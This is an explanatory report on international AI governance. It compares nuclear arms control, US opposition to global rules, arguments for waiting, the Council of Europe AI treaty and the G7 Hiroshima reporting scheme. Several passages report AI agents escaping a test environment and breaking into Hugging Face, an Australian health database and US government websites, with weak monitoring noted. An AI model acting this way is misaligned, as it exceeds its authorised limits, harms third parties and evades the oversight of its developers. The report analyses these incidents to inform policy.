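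IAEA inspectors audit governments' declarations of how much nuclear material they have and where. They count and weigh the material, take samples, measure its radiation, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone moves it between visits. They aim to detect in time if a country diverts enough for one bomb, which the agency puts at about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. They do not check what a country's scientists know. For decades they also looked mainly at declared sites, and Iraq ran a secret weapons program alongside its declared nuclear program until after its defeat in 1991. A protocol agreed in 1997 gives inspectors wider access, but only in countries that accept it.

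Barnard and colleagues had thought a system of this kind offered no real security. It has done better than they expected, since nine countries have nuclear weapons today instead of twenty-five, though American promises to defend allies are part of the reason. But the treaty does not require the five recognized nuclear powers to accept inspections, so it did little about the danger that most worried Barnard and colleagues, an arms race between great powers.

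The treaty's origins also complicate the case for an early AI agreement. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. By then neither had a monopoly to protect. On this reading, an AI agreement might also have to wait until the United States and China reach a stalemate, which may never happen. Zaidi and Dafoe note that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack, and that nobody has found a similar limit for AI.

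### How long agreements take

The table compares how long several nuclear agreements took and when each would arrive if the same interval began in December 2026.

| Starting point | Result | Time taken | Arrival if begun now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch's speech, June 1946 | Non-Proliferation Treaty in force, March 1970 | 24 years | 2050 |
| Baruch's speech, June 1946 | IAEA founded, July 1957 | 11 years | Early 2038 |
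| First American draft of the treaty, August 1965 | Treaty in force, March 1970 | 4½ years | Mid-2031 |
| Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | IAEA founded, July 1957 | 3½ years | Mid-2030 |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Ban on most nuclear tests in force, October 1963 | 1 year | Late 2027 |
| Chernobyl accident, April 1986 | Convention on reporting accidents in force, October 1986 | 6 months | Mid-2027 |

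The AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. An agency that took as long to set up as the IAEA would be late even if that forecast were ten years too early.

Counting from 1946 exaggerates how long it takes to set up an agency, because the superpowers were not seriously negotiating for much of that time. Once they wanted an agency, they had one in under four years. At that speed, a new AI agency would still not open until 2030. A treaty begun now could easily come too late, which is a reason both to start immediately and to look for forms of agreement that governments can reach faster.

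Governments have sometimes cooperated on nuclear risks soon after a shock. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on an emergency hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology began meeting in London within about a year. They coordinated their export controls through shared guidelines, without a treaty. This group is the closest nuclear precedent for the chip controls in Amodei's coalition. Its seven founders were six democracies and the Soviet Union, because membership depended on who could sell the technology.

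### Other reasons not to wait

The Collingridge dilemma, which Amodei once gave as his reason for delaying regulation, comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by the British scholar David Collingridge. Governments that act early know little about the technology they are regulating, but if they wait, they have to change something that industries and armies already depend on. The dilemma alone doesn't favor acting early or late. The case for acting early is that study can reduce ignorance, while dependence on a technology usually keeps growing.

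The Acheson-Lilienthal report shows how early rules can go wrong and how to limit the damage. The report said that producers could "denature" nuclear fuel so that it was useless for bombs without difficult reprocessing, and it would have left reactors using that fuel under national control. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this kind of denaturing is not technically possible. The report also expressed doubt that anyone would soon reproduce fusion, the process that powers the sun, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb six years later. Control of uranium would still have covered hydrogen bombs, because they need a fission bomb to set them off. The Authority that the report proposed would also have regularly redrawn the line between safe and dangerous activities. For AI, that suggests settling early who makes the decisions and what information they can demand, and leaving technical thresholds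 easy to change. Mistaken early rules can still do harm, which is a large part of the case for waiting.

Another argument is that states bargain more fairly before they know who will win. Suppose two states are racing for a technology worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and the race has a 10% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If each is equally likely to win, racing is worth 45 to each, while an agreement that avoids the disaster and splits the gains equally is worth 50, so both should sign. If one state's chance of winning rises to 90%, racing is worth 81 to that state and 9 to its rival. A deal could still benefit both, but the leader will want more than 81, and the rival has to trust it to keep sharing after it has won.

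Overconfidence can rule out a deal. If both states think they have a 60% chance of winning, each demands at least 54 out of 100, and their demands add up to 108. Something similar happened in 1946, when American officials expected a long nuclear monopoly and Stalin expected to catch up. It could happen again with AI, because the United States has far more chips than China, while China's models are only a few months behind, so each government can find reasons to think it will win. Canada and France already know that they are unlikely to win alone, so this argument mostly no longer applies to them.

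Once one state held a lead that the others could neither resist nor reverse, the others would have much less bargaining power. The American nuclear monopoly suggests that such leads are rarer than people fear. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and its secretary of state found that they did not help him in talks with the Soviet Union. Some generals and intellectuals wanted to attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb, but the public was tired of war and planners did not know where the targets were. A lead in AI might be harder to reverse if AI speeds up its own development. The weaker claim that latecomers get worse terms has better evidence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons largely because they had built them before its cutoff date.

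### Whether agreement needs a crisis

The two fastest agreements in the table both followed a frightening event. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, Chatham House, March 2026) argues that rapid progress on governing AI may require one too. In its view, the United States has no incentive to accept international limits when it can regulate its own companies, and China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The paper argues that better summits will not change either position, but a financial collapse or an AI system that escaped control might, because governments under that kind of pressure can override the groups that normally block action.

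Wilkinson and colleagues found that crises mostly speed up institutions that already exist, so they do not recommend waiting for one. In 2008 central banks and finance ministries could act quickly because they already had the staff and legal powers, and the G20 could coordinate them. Poorer countries had little say in the banking rules that followed. In the nuclear cases, too, work had begun before the crises. Diplomats had been discussing a test ban since the 1950s, and the IAEA had issued guidelines on reporting accidents before Chernobyl.

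Even so, a crisis guarantees very little. Hiroshima was about as clear a warning as one can imagine, and an arms race followed. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the response to COVID-19 as disjointed. They think the prospects are best when a crisis hurts all the major powers equally and has an obvious cause. An AI-assisted cyberattack on one country, which blames another, would meet neither condition and could easily make the race worse. Chernobyl is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the convention on reporting accidents required governments to tell their neighbors about a radioactive leak, which is much easier to accept than a limit on what they may build.

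Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, argue that if the world waits for a disaster before building serious institutions, it "will already have failed". Both worked on the UN's advisory body on AI. They want an international AI agency to collect evidence, support common safety tests and help governments learn to regulate, but not to license every model. A coalition of willing states could start it without waiting for the United States or China. They name Britain, France, Japan, India, Singapore and the Gulf states as candidates, so they are choosing members by interest and ability rather than by whether they hold elections.

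Chesterman and Hall's agency is much like the preparation that Wilkinson and colleagues call for, so the two positions differ mainly on how much governments will do before they are frightened. The nuclear record suggests that governments can set up modest bodies before a scare, but that binding limits are much harder to agree on without one. Relying on a scare is risky, since it has to be bad enough to move governments and mild enough to leave them able to act. If the first serious failure is an AI system that nobody can shut down, governments may not be able to negotiate afterwards.

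A demonstration might have some of the same effect without the damage, as when Claude Mythos Preview changed Amodei's mind about binding rules.

Chatham House recommends drafting AI agreements now and leaving enforcement and limits on sovereignty until governments approve the agreements and bring them into force. Barnard and colleagues wrote their plan for nuclear control in weeks, but the negotiations failed over what each country would give up, when it would do so, and who would punish violators. Drafting an AI treaty early while postponing those questions would leave most of the difficult work undone.

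### Where the comparison fails

Most of the differences between AI and nuclear weapons make AI harder to control. Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and radioactive, while AI models are software that anyone with a copy can duplicate. Hatz finds that researchers therefore look to chips as the nearest equivalent to these materials. One of them, Baker, thinks verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. But chips don't emit radiation that would reveal their location, and controlling them does little to contain a model whose weights are already public.

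The amount of computing needed to train a dangerous model also keeps changing, whereas the IAEA can use much the same figures for a bomb's worth of plutonium year after year. If AI training costs keep falling at Amodei's estimated rate of fourfold a year, matching a model that costs $1 billion to train would cost about $16 million three years later. A rule based on chips could therefore restrain the most advanced developers for a while but would do much less to keep older abilities from spreading.

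Governments controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas companies develop most frontier AI. Negotiators in 1946 could in principle promise to hand over their countries' nuclear plants because the state controlled them. To carry out a similar promise about AI, a US president would first need legal power over Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. An international monopoly on AI would also be far more intrusive than the nuclear one proposed in 1946, because AI is a general-purpose technology. Hospitals and banks use it every day, while the nuclear industry of 1946 had hardly any civilian customers. A monopoly covering only the largest training runs would avoid much of this problem, though someone would have to keep deciding which runs to include.

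Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful despite these differences, partly because people can learn as much from failures as from successes. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that a country will not think an agreement is fair if it locks in a rival's lead. Amodei's offer to work with China on safety while keeping the chip controls has the same weakness.

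## The United States' refusal of global rules and the case for waiting

Any agreement on frontier AI needs the United States, but since early 2025 its government has refused to accept international rules. American officials expect AI to transform the world, and they argue that rules written now would do more harm than good.

### From Paris to the Security Council

In February 2025 France hosted the AI Action Summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. It ended with a non-binding statement on making AI open, inclusive, safe and environmentally sustainable. More than 60 nations signed it, including China and India (Associated Press, 2025), but the United States and Britain did not.

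The two governments had nearly opposite complaints. Britain said it agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked practical clarity about global governance and was too weak on national security. It signed other agreements at the summit, on cybersecurity and sustainability, and denied that it was following Washington. A tougher text might have gained Britain's support, but it would have been even less acceptable to the United States.

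Vice President JD Vance gave the American view in a speech at the AI summit. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and that the future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: making American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, keeping ideological bias out of AI, and helping workers. Vance also told governments to be suspicious when a large company asks for safety rules, and warned them against technology partnerships with authoritarian states. So he thought democracies had a common interest in AI, but he wanted them to pursue it by working with American companies.

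Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took a harder line at the United Nations that September, rejecting "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies (Axios, 2025). In the same speech, he dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation" (CSIS, *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*).

The fullest official statement of the position is *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), delivered in New Delhi in February 2026. Kratsios argued that AI governance has to be local because it serves particular people with particular needs. He supported national rules for specific uses and sectors, including protections for children and workers. He said a focus on "speculative risks" entrenches big companies and shuts out developing countries. He also offered those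 countries loans, technical volunteers and help for their own AI companies if they built on American technology.

The United States nevertheless signed the summit's Delhi Declaration, along with China, the EU and the rest of the G7. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes that the declaration refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks, and suggests that Washington may accept such cooperation. The United States objects to binding rules and new institutions.

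President Trump repeated the objection to the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026, rejecting any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The United States would monitor the technology through its Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). A day later, the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of advanced AI, including loss of human control. Kratsios told the council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* reports that he also saw no grounds for pausing development.

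Before the General Assembly, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had called for binding safety measures. Neither the United States nor China supported them (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Each can use the other's absence to excuse its own, and the countries that called for rules have few frontier developers to regulate.

### Why waiting might be right

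Some of the best evidence for waiting comes from Amodei, who now wants binding rules. A footnote to the June 2026 essay describes Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. When the company set a fixed list of requirements for future models, requirements that mattered very little were likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. Amodei says this has happened several times.

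The 95% figure looks more like a rough impression than a measurement, but the example is strong. Anthropic wrote the list, knew its models better than any regulator could, and was free to change the list at any time. A legislature knows less and moves more slowly. A treaty is even harder to correct, because a change usually needs the consent of many governments, some of which may have come to prefer the flawed rule.

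Public policy has gone out of date in the same way. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the AI principles of a House task force, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The task force had published them less than two years earlier. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by their use and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out the next year, and legislators had to add some, which they could do because the draft was not yet law.

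Early rules may also protect the companies already ahead, which have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, as Axios points out. Anthropic's plan would exempt small developers, but a company that outgrew the exemption would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor.

However, the leading companies can still write private rules if the United States refuses public ones. According to Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to set up a "Standards Authority for Frontier AI", which they hope to launch by early 2027. People worried about incumbents probably have at least as much reason to worry about this body as about a public regulator, which has to answer to elected politicians.

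A third drawback is losing the good that AI would have done in the meantime. If a rule delays for a year a drug that would save 100,000 people annually, 100,000 people will die who would have been saved, and hardly anyone will know who they were. Kratsios compares AI to nuclear power, which he thinks fear held back for decades. The comparison is a reasonable warning about national regulation but a poor argument against international bodies, since the IAEA was set up partly to promote nuclear power.

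Rivals may also refuse to sign a treaty, or sign and cheat. Democracies are at a disadvantage because their courts, journalists and opposition parties make secret violations harder to sustain. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then ran an enormous secret weapons program, while the United States had already closed its own. This history gives American officials good reason to reject an AI treaty that nobody can verify. As Ryan argues, it is also a reason to start work on verification early.

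A defender of waiting can also say that AI would still be subject to law without global rules. Countries can try different rules and copy the ones that work, whereas if a single global rule is mistaken, every country makes the same mistake. Courts can deal with harms that no legislator foresaw. OpenAI already faces a lawsuit under California law over an incident in July 2026, when its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

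This works less well when the harm crosses a border. In June 2026, another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health database. According to Görgen, OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian government on September 10, through a public mailbox. Rules about how Australians use AI would not have prevented the intrusion, because the agent belonged to an American company. Lawsuits also cannot fully compensate for a disaster that costs more than the responsible company is worth.

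### Slow diffusion and resilience

Some researchers favor waiting because they think there is more time than AI companies believe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world roughly as electricity did, profoundly but over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and the slow process of people and organizations adapting to them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices first. Hospitals, banks and armies have even more reason to be careful, since their mistakes can kill people or lose a lot of money.

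On this view, a sudden jump in AI capabilities would not affect society all at once, so governments would have time to respond to problems as they appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favor making society more resilient to harm from any source over treaties that try to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. They doubt that such limits can be enforced and worry that concentrating AI in a few organizations would create single points of failure.

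Phishing illustrates the case for defenses outside the model. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so making the model refuse would block honest users too. Email filters and better login security can stop the thief without anyone having to judge intent. Similarly, defenders can use AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them.

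This argument is stronger because open-weight models trail closed ones by three months, so a rule that restrains only the leading companies gives defenders little more time than that to patch their systems.

But slow diffusion protects only against dangers that come from wide use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during testing, before any hospital or bank had to decide whether to adopt them. AI that automates AI research would also be used inside a few companies that are eager to have it. METR's evidence of faster progress comes from one such company, Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy as a whole but wrong about the laboratories, where the most serious dangers are likely to start.

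Resilience often requires international cooperation too. At the Security Council, Sam Altman asked for fast incident reporting and secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to warn one another of new vulnerabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Someone who expects AI to spread slowly could support both measures without changing any other opinion.

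### Comparing the two mistakes

The disagreement over waiting depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early rule has probability m of being misaimed, which would do 20 units of harm through wasted effort and lost benefits. If governments wait, the danger has probability q of arriving before they act, which would do 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 20m from acting early and 100q from waiting, so acting early is better when 20m is less than 100q. If m is 0.6, acting early is better when q exceeds 0.12.

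This calculation favors early rules too much, because it assumes that a misaimed rule still prevents the disaster. If a misaimed rule prevents nothing, the loss from acting early is 20m from the mistake plus 100qm from the disasters it fails to stop. With m at 0.6, early rules are then better only if q exceeds 0.30. The table shows how high q must be for acting early to be better.

| Chance that an early rule is misaimed (m) | If a misaimed rule still protects | If a misaimed rule does not protect | If it does not protect, but a review cuts its cost to 5 |
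|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | Never | 0.45 |

When an early rule is almost certain to miss, waiting is better no matter how likely the disaster is. Amodei saw AI in roughly this way in 2023. But a disaster ten times as harmful would cut every threshold to a tenth. So people who fear extinction and people who fear a bad year of cyberattacks can agree on how likely a disaster is and how likely an early rule is to miss, and still disagree about what to do.

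The value of m depends heavily on the kind of rule. A limit on training compute is easy to misaim, since it does not count the extra computing that reasoning models use on each answer. A duty to report serious incidents is much harder to get wrong, because regulators don't have to guess which danger will come first. At the Security Council, Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Evidence also lowers m. Regulators learned from Claude Mythos Preview what a dangerous hacking ability looks like, so they can now write a test for it.

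The chance that AI does serious damage during the delay, q, depends on how fast AI improves, how much warning a danger gives, and how long governments take to respond, which for treaties has usually been years. Forecasts have shortened, which favors acting early. In September 2025 the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that AI might surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years, or perhaps ten, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council*. Fourteen months later Shane Legg thought AI would probably match most people before 2028. These forecasts came from different people, and neither is an estimate of q, since powerful AI could arrive in 2027 and do no serious damage before 2031. Still, anyone who has shortened their forecast should also have raised their estimate of q somewhat.

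Review clauses reduce the harm from a misaimed rule. A rule can expire after two years unless governments renew it, or a technical committee can update the tests without reopening the treaty. In the example, reducing that harm from 20 to 5 lowers the threshold from 0.30 to 0.08 when m is 0.6. A review might also redirect the rule in time to prevent the disaster, which would lower the threshold further.

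Expiry dates let companies lobby at every renewal, and a useful law can lapse by accident. An American law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress had not renewed it. An expiry date makes more sense when the rule is mostly a guess, but when the danger is severe, it is safer to keep the rule in force and review it automatically.

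### Washington's move toward testing

By the summer of 2026, the Trump administration had moved somewhat away from its public position because it feared cyberattacks. It intervened twice to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios reported that officials privately admitted they could no longer leave the industry alone. In his June essay, Amodei welcomed an executive order that gave the government a somewhat larger role.

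The United States rejects global governance of AI, but it still tests models and works with foreign testers. The administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept it open, and the center still convenes an international network of similar institutes, according to Brookings. The center also ran the government's test of DeepSeek's safeguards.

The pressure increased in September, when researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found that OpenAI's agents had also got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI had not noticed these breaches. Roytburg reports that when Amodei called for companies to slow down, Trump described the existential threat from AI as a "hoax" and said the only safeguard needed was a president with a "high IQ".

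On September 29, 2026, after a lunch at the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and to give staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also agreed to hire outside auditors, who would report to an independent board committee. Trump called the document "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism. Duball notes that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that break their public promises.

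*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves other questions unanswered. The framework avoids the mistake described in Amodei's footnote because it sets broad aims and lets each company work out the details, so companies can drop a test as soon as they notice it is useless.

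Its main weakness is that the government may learn little from it. Waiting is worthwhile only if somebody uses the time to work out what good rules would be. The disclosure laws that Amodei first supported were meant to help with that. Görgen points out that under the Joint Commitment, no public authority receives the auditors' reports. An audit could therefore find that a company's controls had failed, and the law might still be no better designed two years later than it is now.

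Trump defended self-policing by saying that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that they can when a company agrees. However, companies do not always listen, even to their own employees. According to New York Times reporting that Duball and Görgen both describe, OpenAI employees warned about weak monitoring months before the attack on Hugging Face, but managers wanted testing to move quickly. An auditor who reports only to the board may face the same pressure for speed.

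The events of 2026 have made it hard to keep calling the risks of AI hacking speculative. They have done less to resolve the worry that rules would target the wrong things. Governments know much more about testing for hacking than about testing whether a model would resist human control, and a detailed treaty on resistance to control could easily become the kind of list that Amodei regrets. The worry about cheating also remains until someone can verify what Chinese developers are doing. Neither worry applies to sharing incident reports and test methods, which would require little of the United States and make a later treaty more likely to get the rules right.

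Kratsios's claim that governance should be local has held up worst, because a country that relies on American models has limited control over its own AI. In June, for example, an order from Washington cut off Anthropic's foreign customers.

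## The Council of Europe treaty and the G7 reporting scheme

Although the United States opposes global rules on AI, democracies have already made several agreements. The most ambitious is a binding treaty, which the United States helped negotiate and signed in September 2024, under President Biden. The G7 has a voluntary reporting scheme for companies, and several governments run institutes that test AI models together. Governments designed all three when, by most forecasts, they had more time to prepare than they seem to have now.

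### A treaty about human rights

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council's 46 members negotiated it with the European Union and eleven other states: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Argentina, Peru, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the talks were open to interested states "sharing the values and aims" of the Council, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. The negotiating group was fairly close to a coalition of democracies, although it included Turkey, Azerbaijan and the Holy See, which holds no public elections.

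The treaty mainly concerns AI's effects on people's rights. Suppose a city uses AI to decide who gets housing benefit, and the system turns down an applicant. Under the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), the applicant should be able to get enough information to contest the decision and have somewhere to complain. Other articles cover privacy, discrimination, reliability and the labeling of AI-generated content. Governments must also protect courts, elections and public debate from AI that could undermine them. Article 16 requires governments to identify and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including by testing systems before first use "where appropriate".

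Most of these duties allow a government to "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so a country whose laws already protect people well enough does not have to change them. According to the explanatory report, governments can also use guidance and other measures with no legal force, and the drafters did not intend to create new human rights. This flexibility makes it easy for countries with very different legal systems to join, but hard to prove that one of them has broken the treaty.

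The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies working for them. For all other companies, governments can either apply the treaty's main chapters or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. This choice was a compromise between the United States, which wanted to leave private companies out unless a country opted in, and the EU, which wanted to include them. Each government must declare what it will do. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists three declarations. Norway will apply the treaty's chapters to companies, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will rely mainly on its AI Act.

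Governments do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, though these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. National defense is excluded entirely. The treaty would normally apply to a police force that scanned faces at a demonstration, because ordinary police work is not exempt, but an intelligence agency could do the same and claim the national security exemption. One of the six goals of Amodei's coalition is to reject AI-powered repression. This treaty is the closest democracies have come to a binding promise to do so, but it exempts some of the agencies most able to carry out such repression.

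### Follow-up and ratification

The treaty has no inspectors, court or penalties. The countries that join will meet in a Conference of the Parties, which can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the treaty and help settle disputes. Each country must have an independent body at home to oversee compliance, and must report to the conference within two years of joining. A country can leave with about three months' notice. Amendments take effect only after every country that has joined accepts them.

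One clause covers what to do about a member that stops sharing the group's values, a problem Amodei's proposal leaves open. If the Council of Europe expels a country for serious violations of human rights or the rule of law, the conference can restrict that country's participation. The Council expelled Russia in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But a country can become much more autocratic without being expelled, as Turkey and Azerbaijan have.

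The treaty has had 21 signatories since Albania signed in June (Council of Europe, 2026). They are 20 countries and the EU, which signed on behalf of its members, including France and Germany. The treaty takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, at least three of which must be member states of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified on May 15, 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but it does not count toward those three because it is not a member state.

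On October 23, 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database still listed no other ratification. The treaty can come into force no sooner than three months after the fifth ratification, so the earliest possible date is in February 2027, more than five years after a committee finished outlining it in December 2021. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took less time to get from its first American draft to entry into force, even though most countries had to give up the option of having nuclear weapons to join it.

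Signing commits a country to very little until it ratifies. The United States is very unlikely to ratify the treaty under an administration that rejects binding international rules, so the treaty will probably come into force without the country where most frontier AI companies are based.

### If a company trained a system more capable than people

Suppose the treaty is in force, and a company in one of its member countries trains an AI system that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything. The treaty would apply as follows:

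1. The system would count as AI. The treaty's definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, and it has no threshold for ability or compute.
2. While the company was still developing the system, the treaty would mostly not apply. Article 3 leaves out research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
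3. Once the company released the system, its duties would depend on where it was. Norway would have to apply the treaty's main chapters, whereas Ukraine could choose something else, such as a voluntary code.
4. If the government took over the system for national security, it would no longer have to apply the treaty to that work. If it used the system for national defense, the treaty would not apply at all.
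5. Where the treaty did apply, the government would need measures to assess and reduce the risks. It would also have to consider whether to ban or suspend "certain uses", but each government decides for itself which uses are unacceptable.

The research exemption matters most for superintelligence. A company could use a model internally for months to design the next one, and it is unclear whether giving a model to the company's own staff makes it "available for use". The exception for risky tests is hard to apply in advance, because a company that trusts its test environment will conclude that its test is exempt. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a test environment. Such an escape could easily have exposed private data, so the treaty would probably cover a test like that.

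Despite the exemption, governments still have one duty under Article 25, which is to exchange relevant information about AI's significant effects on rights and democracy, including risks that emerge in research. If Britain had ratified the treaty and learned that Google DeepMind had trained such a system in London, it would have to tell the other members "as appropriate", with no deadline. But it could withhold the information by calling it a matter of national security.

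In a paragraph about decisions that affect people's rights, the Council of Europe's explanatory report recommends, where appropriate, building in limits that a system cannot override and keeping the system responsive to its human operator. This is the closest the report comes to addressing the danger of losing control of AI. Many safety researchers want these measures, but the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. The treaty does not mention AI that resists human control, the theft of model weights or the automation of AI research, and no article requires a government to stop or delay a training run.

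The treaty adds little about how governments should protect life when the threat is an AI system. A defender of the treaty could sensibly argue that a government would violate Article 4 if it let a company build something able to kill millions, because human rights include the right to life. But governments already have a duty to protect life under older human rights treaties.

The EU's AI Act does much more. It generally requires developers of models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The rules on AI models became enforceable on August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). They also cover American companies that sell their models in the EU. But the EU passed this law before it ratified the treaty and did not need the treaty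 to pass it. The Act has a similar gap, since it excludes systems used exclusively for national security, according to a proposal published by EU Monitor.

### The Hiroshima Process

The G7 moved much faster, launching the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023 and adopting a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on October 30. The code sets out eleven actions, including testing models before release, watching for misuse afterwards, protecting model weights and helping people to recognize AI-generated content. It asks developers to check whether their models could help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, copy themselves or train other models. The binding treaty adopted the following May does not address AI's role in building more AI. Governments can probably be more ambitious when compliance is voluntary.

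The G7 was a reasonable group to write such a code because it includes the United States and its members' rules already had much in common. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa analyzed AI regulation in the G7 countries and found it highly interoperable, which means companies can follow one set of rules without breaking another.

At first there was no way to monitor whether companies followed the code. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find one, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). After a pilot with 20 organizations in ten countries, the OECD launched a reporting framework in February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire on subjects including how they identify risks, secure information, govern themselves and research safety (CADE's *OECD introduces reporting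 system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*). The OECD publishes the answers in full and invites companies to update them every year.

On May 28, 2026, the OECD (2026) launched a second version of the G7 reporting scheme. Companies that develop models now get different questions than companies that build applications or only use AI, and the questionnaire takes account of AI agents. The OECD also simplified the form, mainly to attract small and medium-sized businesses.

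The OECD's list had 60 reports by November 30, 2026, 25 of them from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They come from about 45 organizations, including the company that runs the Paris metro and a preparatory school in South Korea. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have reported in both years. The list has no reports from Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. More than 50 organizations promised in May to use the new version, but only about 20 of them had reported by the end of November. Those that had not yet used it include Amazon, which reported in 2025, and Mistral AI, France's best-known model developer.

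### What the company reports contain

OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analyzed 20 reports from the first year. Companies differed in which risks concerned them and how they evaluated them, according to OECD's *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management*. Many described increasingly sophisticated methods, such as deliberately trying to make a model misbehave and using other AI tools to study what it does (OECD, 2025). Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, attributes part of the wide variation to the questionnaire's loose structure, and notes that companies often cited EU law as an influence on their AI governance. This suggests the reports partly record what companies do because of binding rules elsewhere.

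In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study for Brookings, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) list the length of each submission, including 10 pages from the Japanese start-up Abeja, 18 from Hitachi and 23 from Amazon. They conclude that the framework is an unusually attractive place to build agreement on how to reduce AI's risks, but they recommend raising awareness of it, settling who the reports are for and strengthening verification of what companies write.

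Verification is the biggest problem. The OECD does not check reports before publishing them, and the companies alone are responsible for their accuracy. Even an honest report may miss what matters. OpenAI submitted its first report in April 2025, over a year before its agents attacked Hugging Face. A questionnaire about a company's procedures can't show whether managers will follow those procedures when they are in a hurry.

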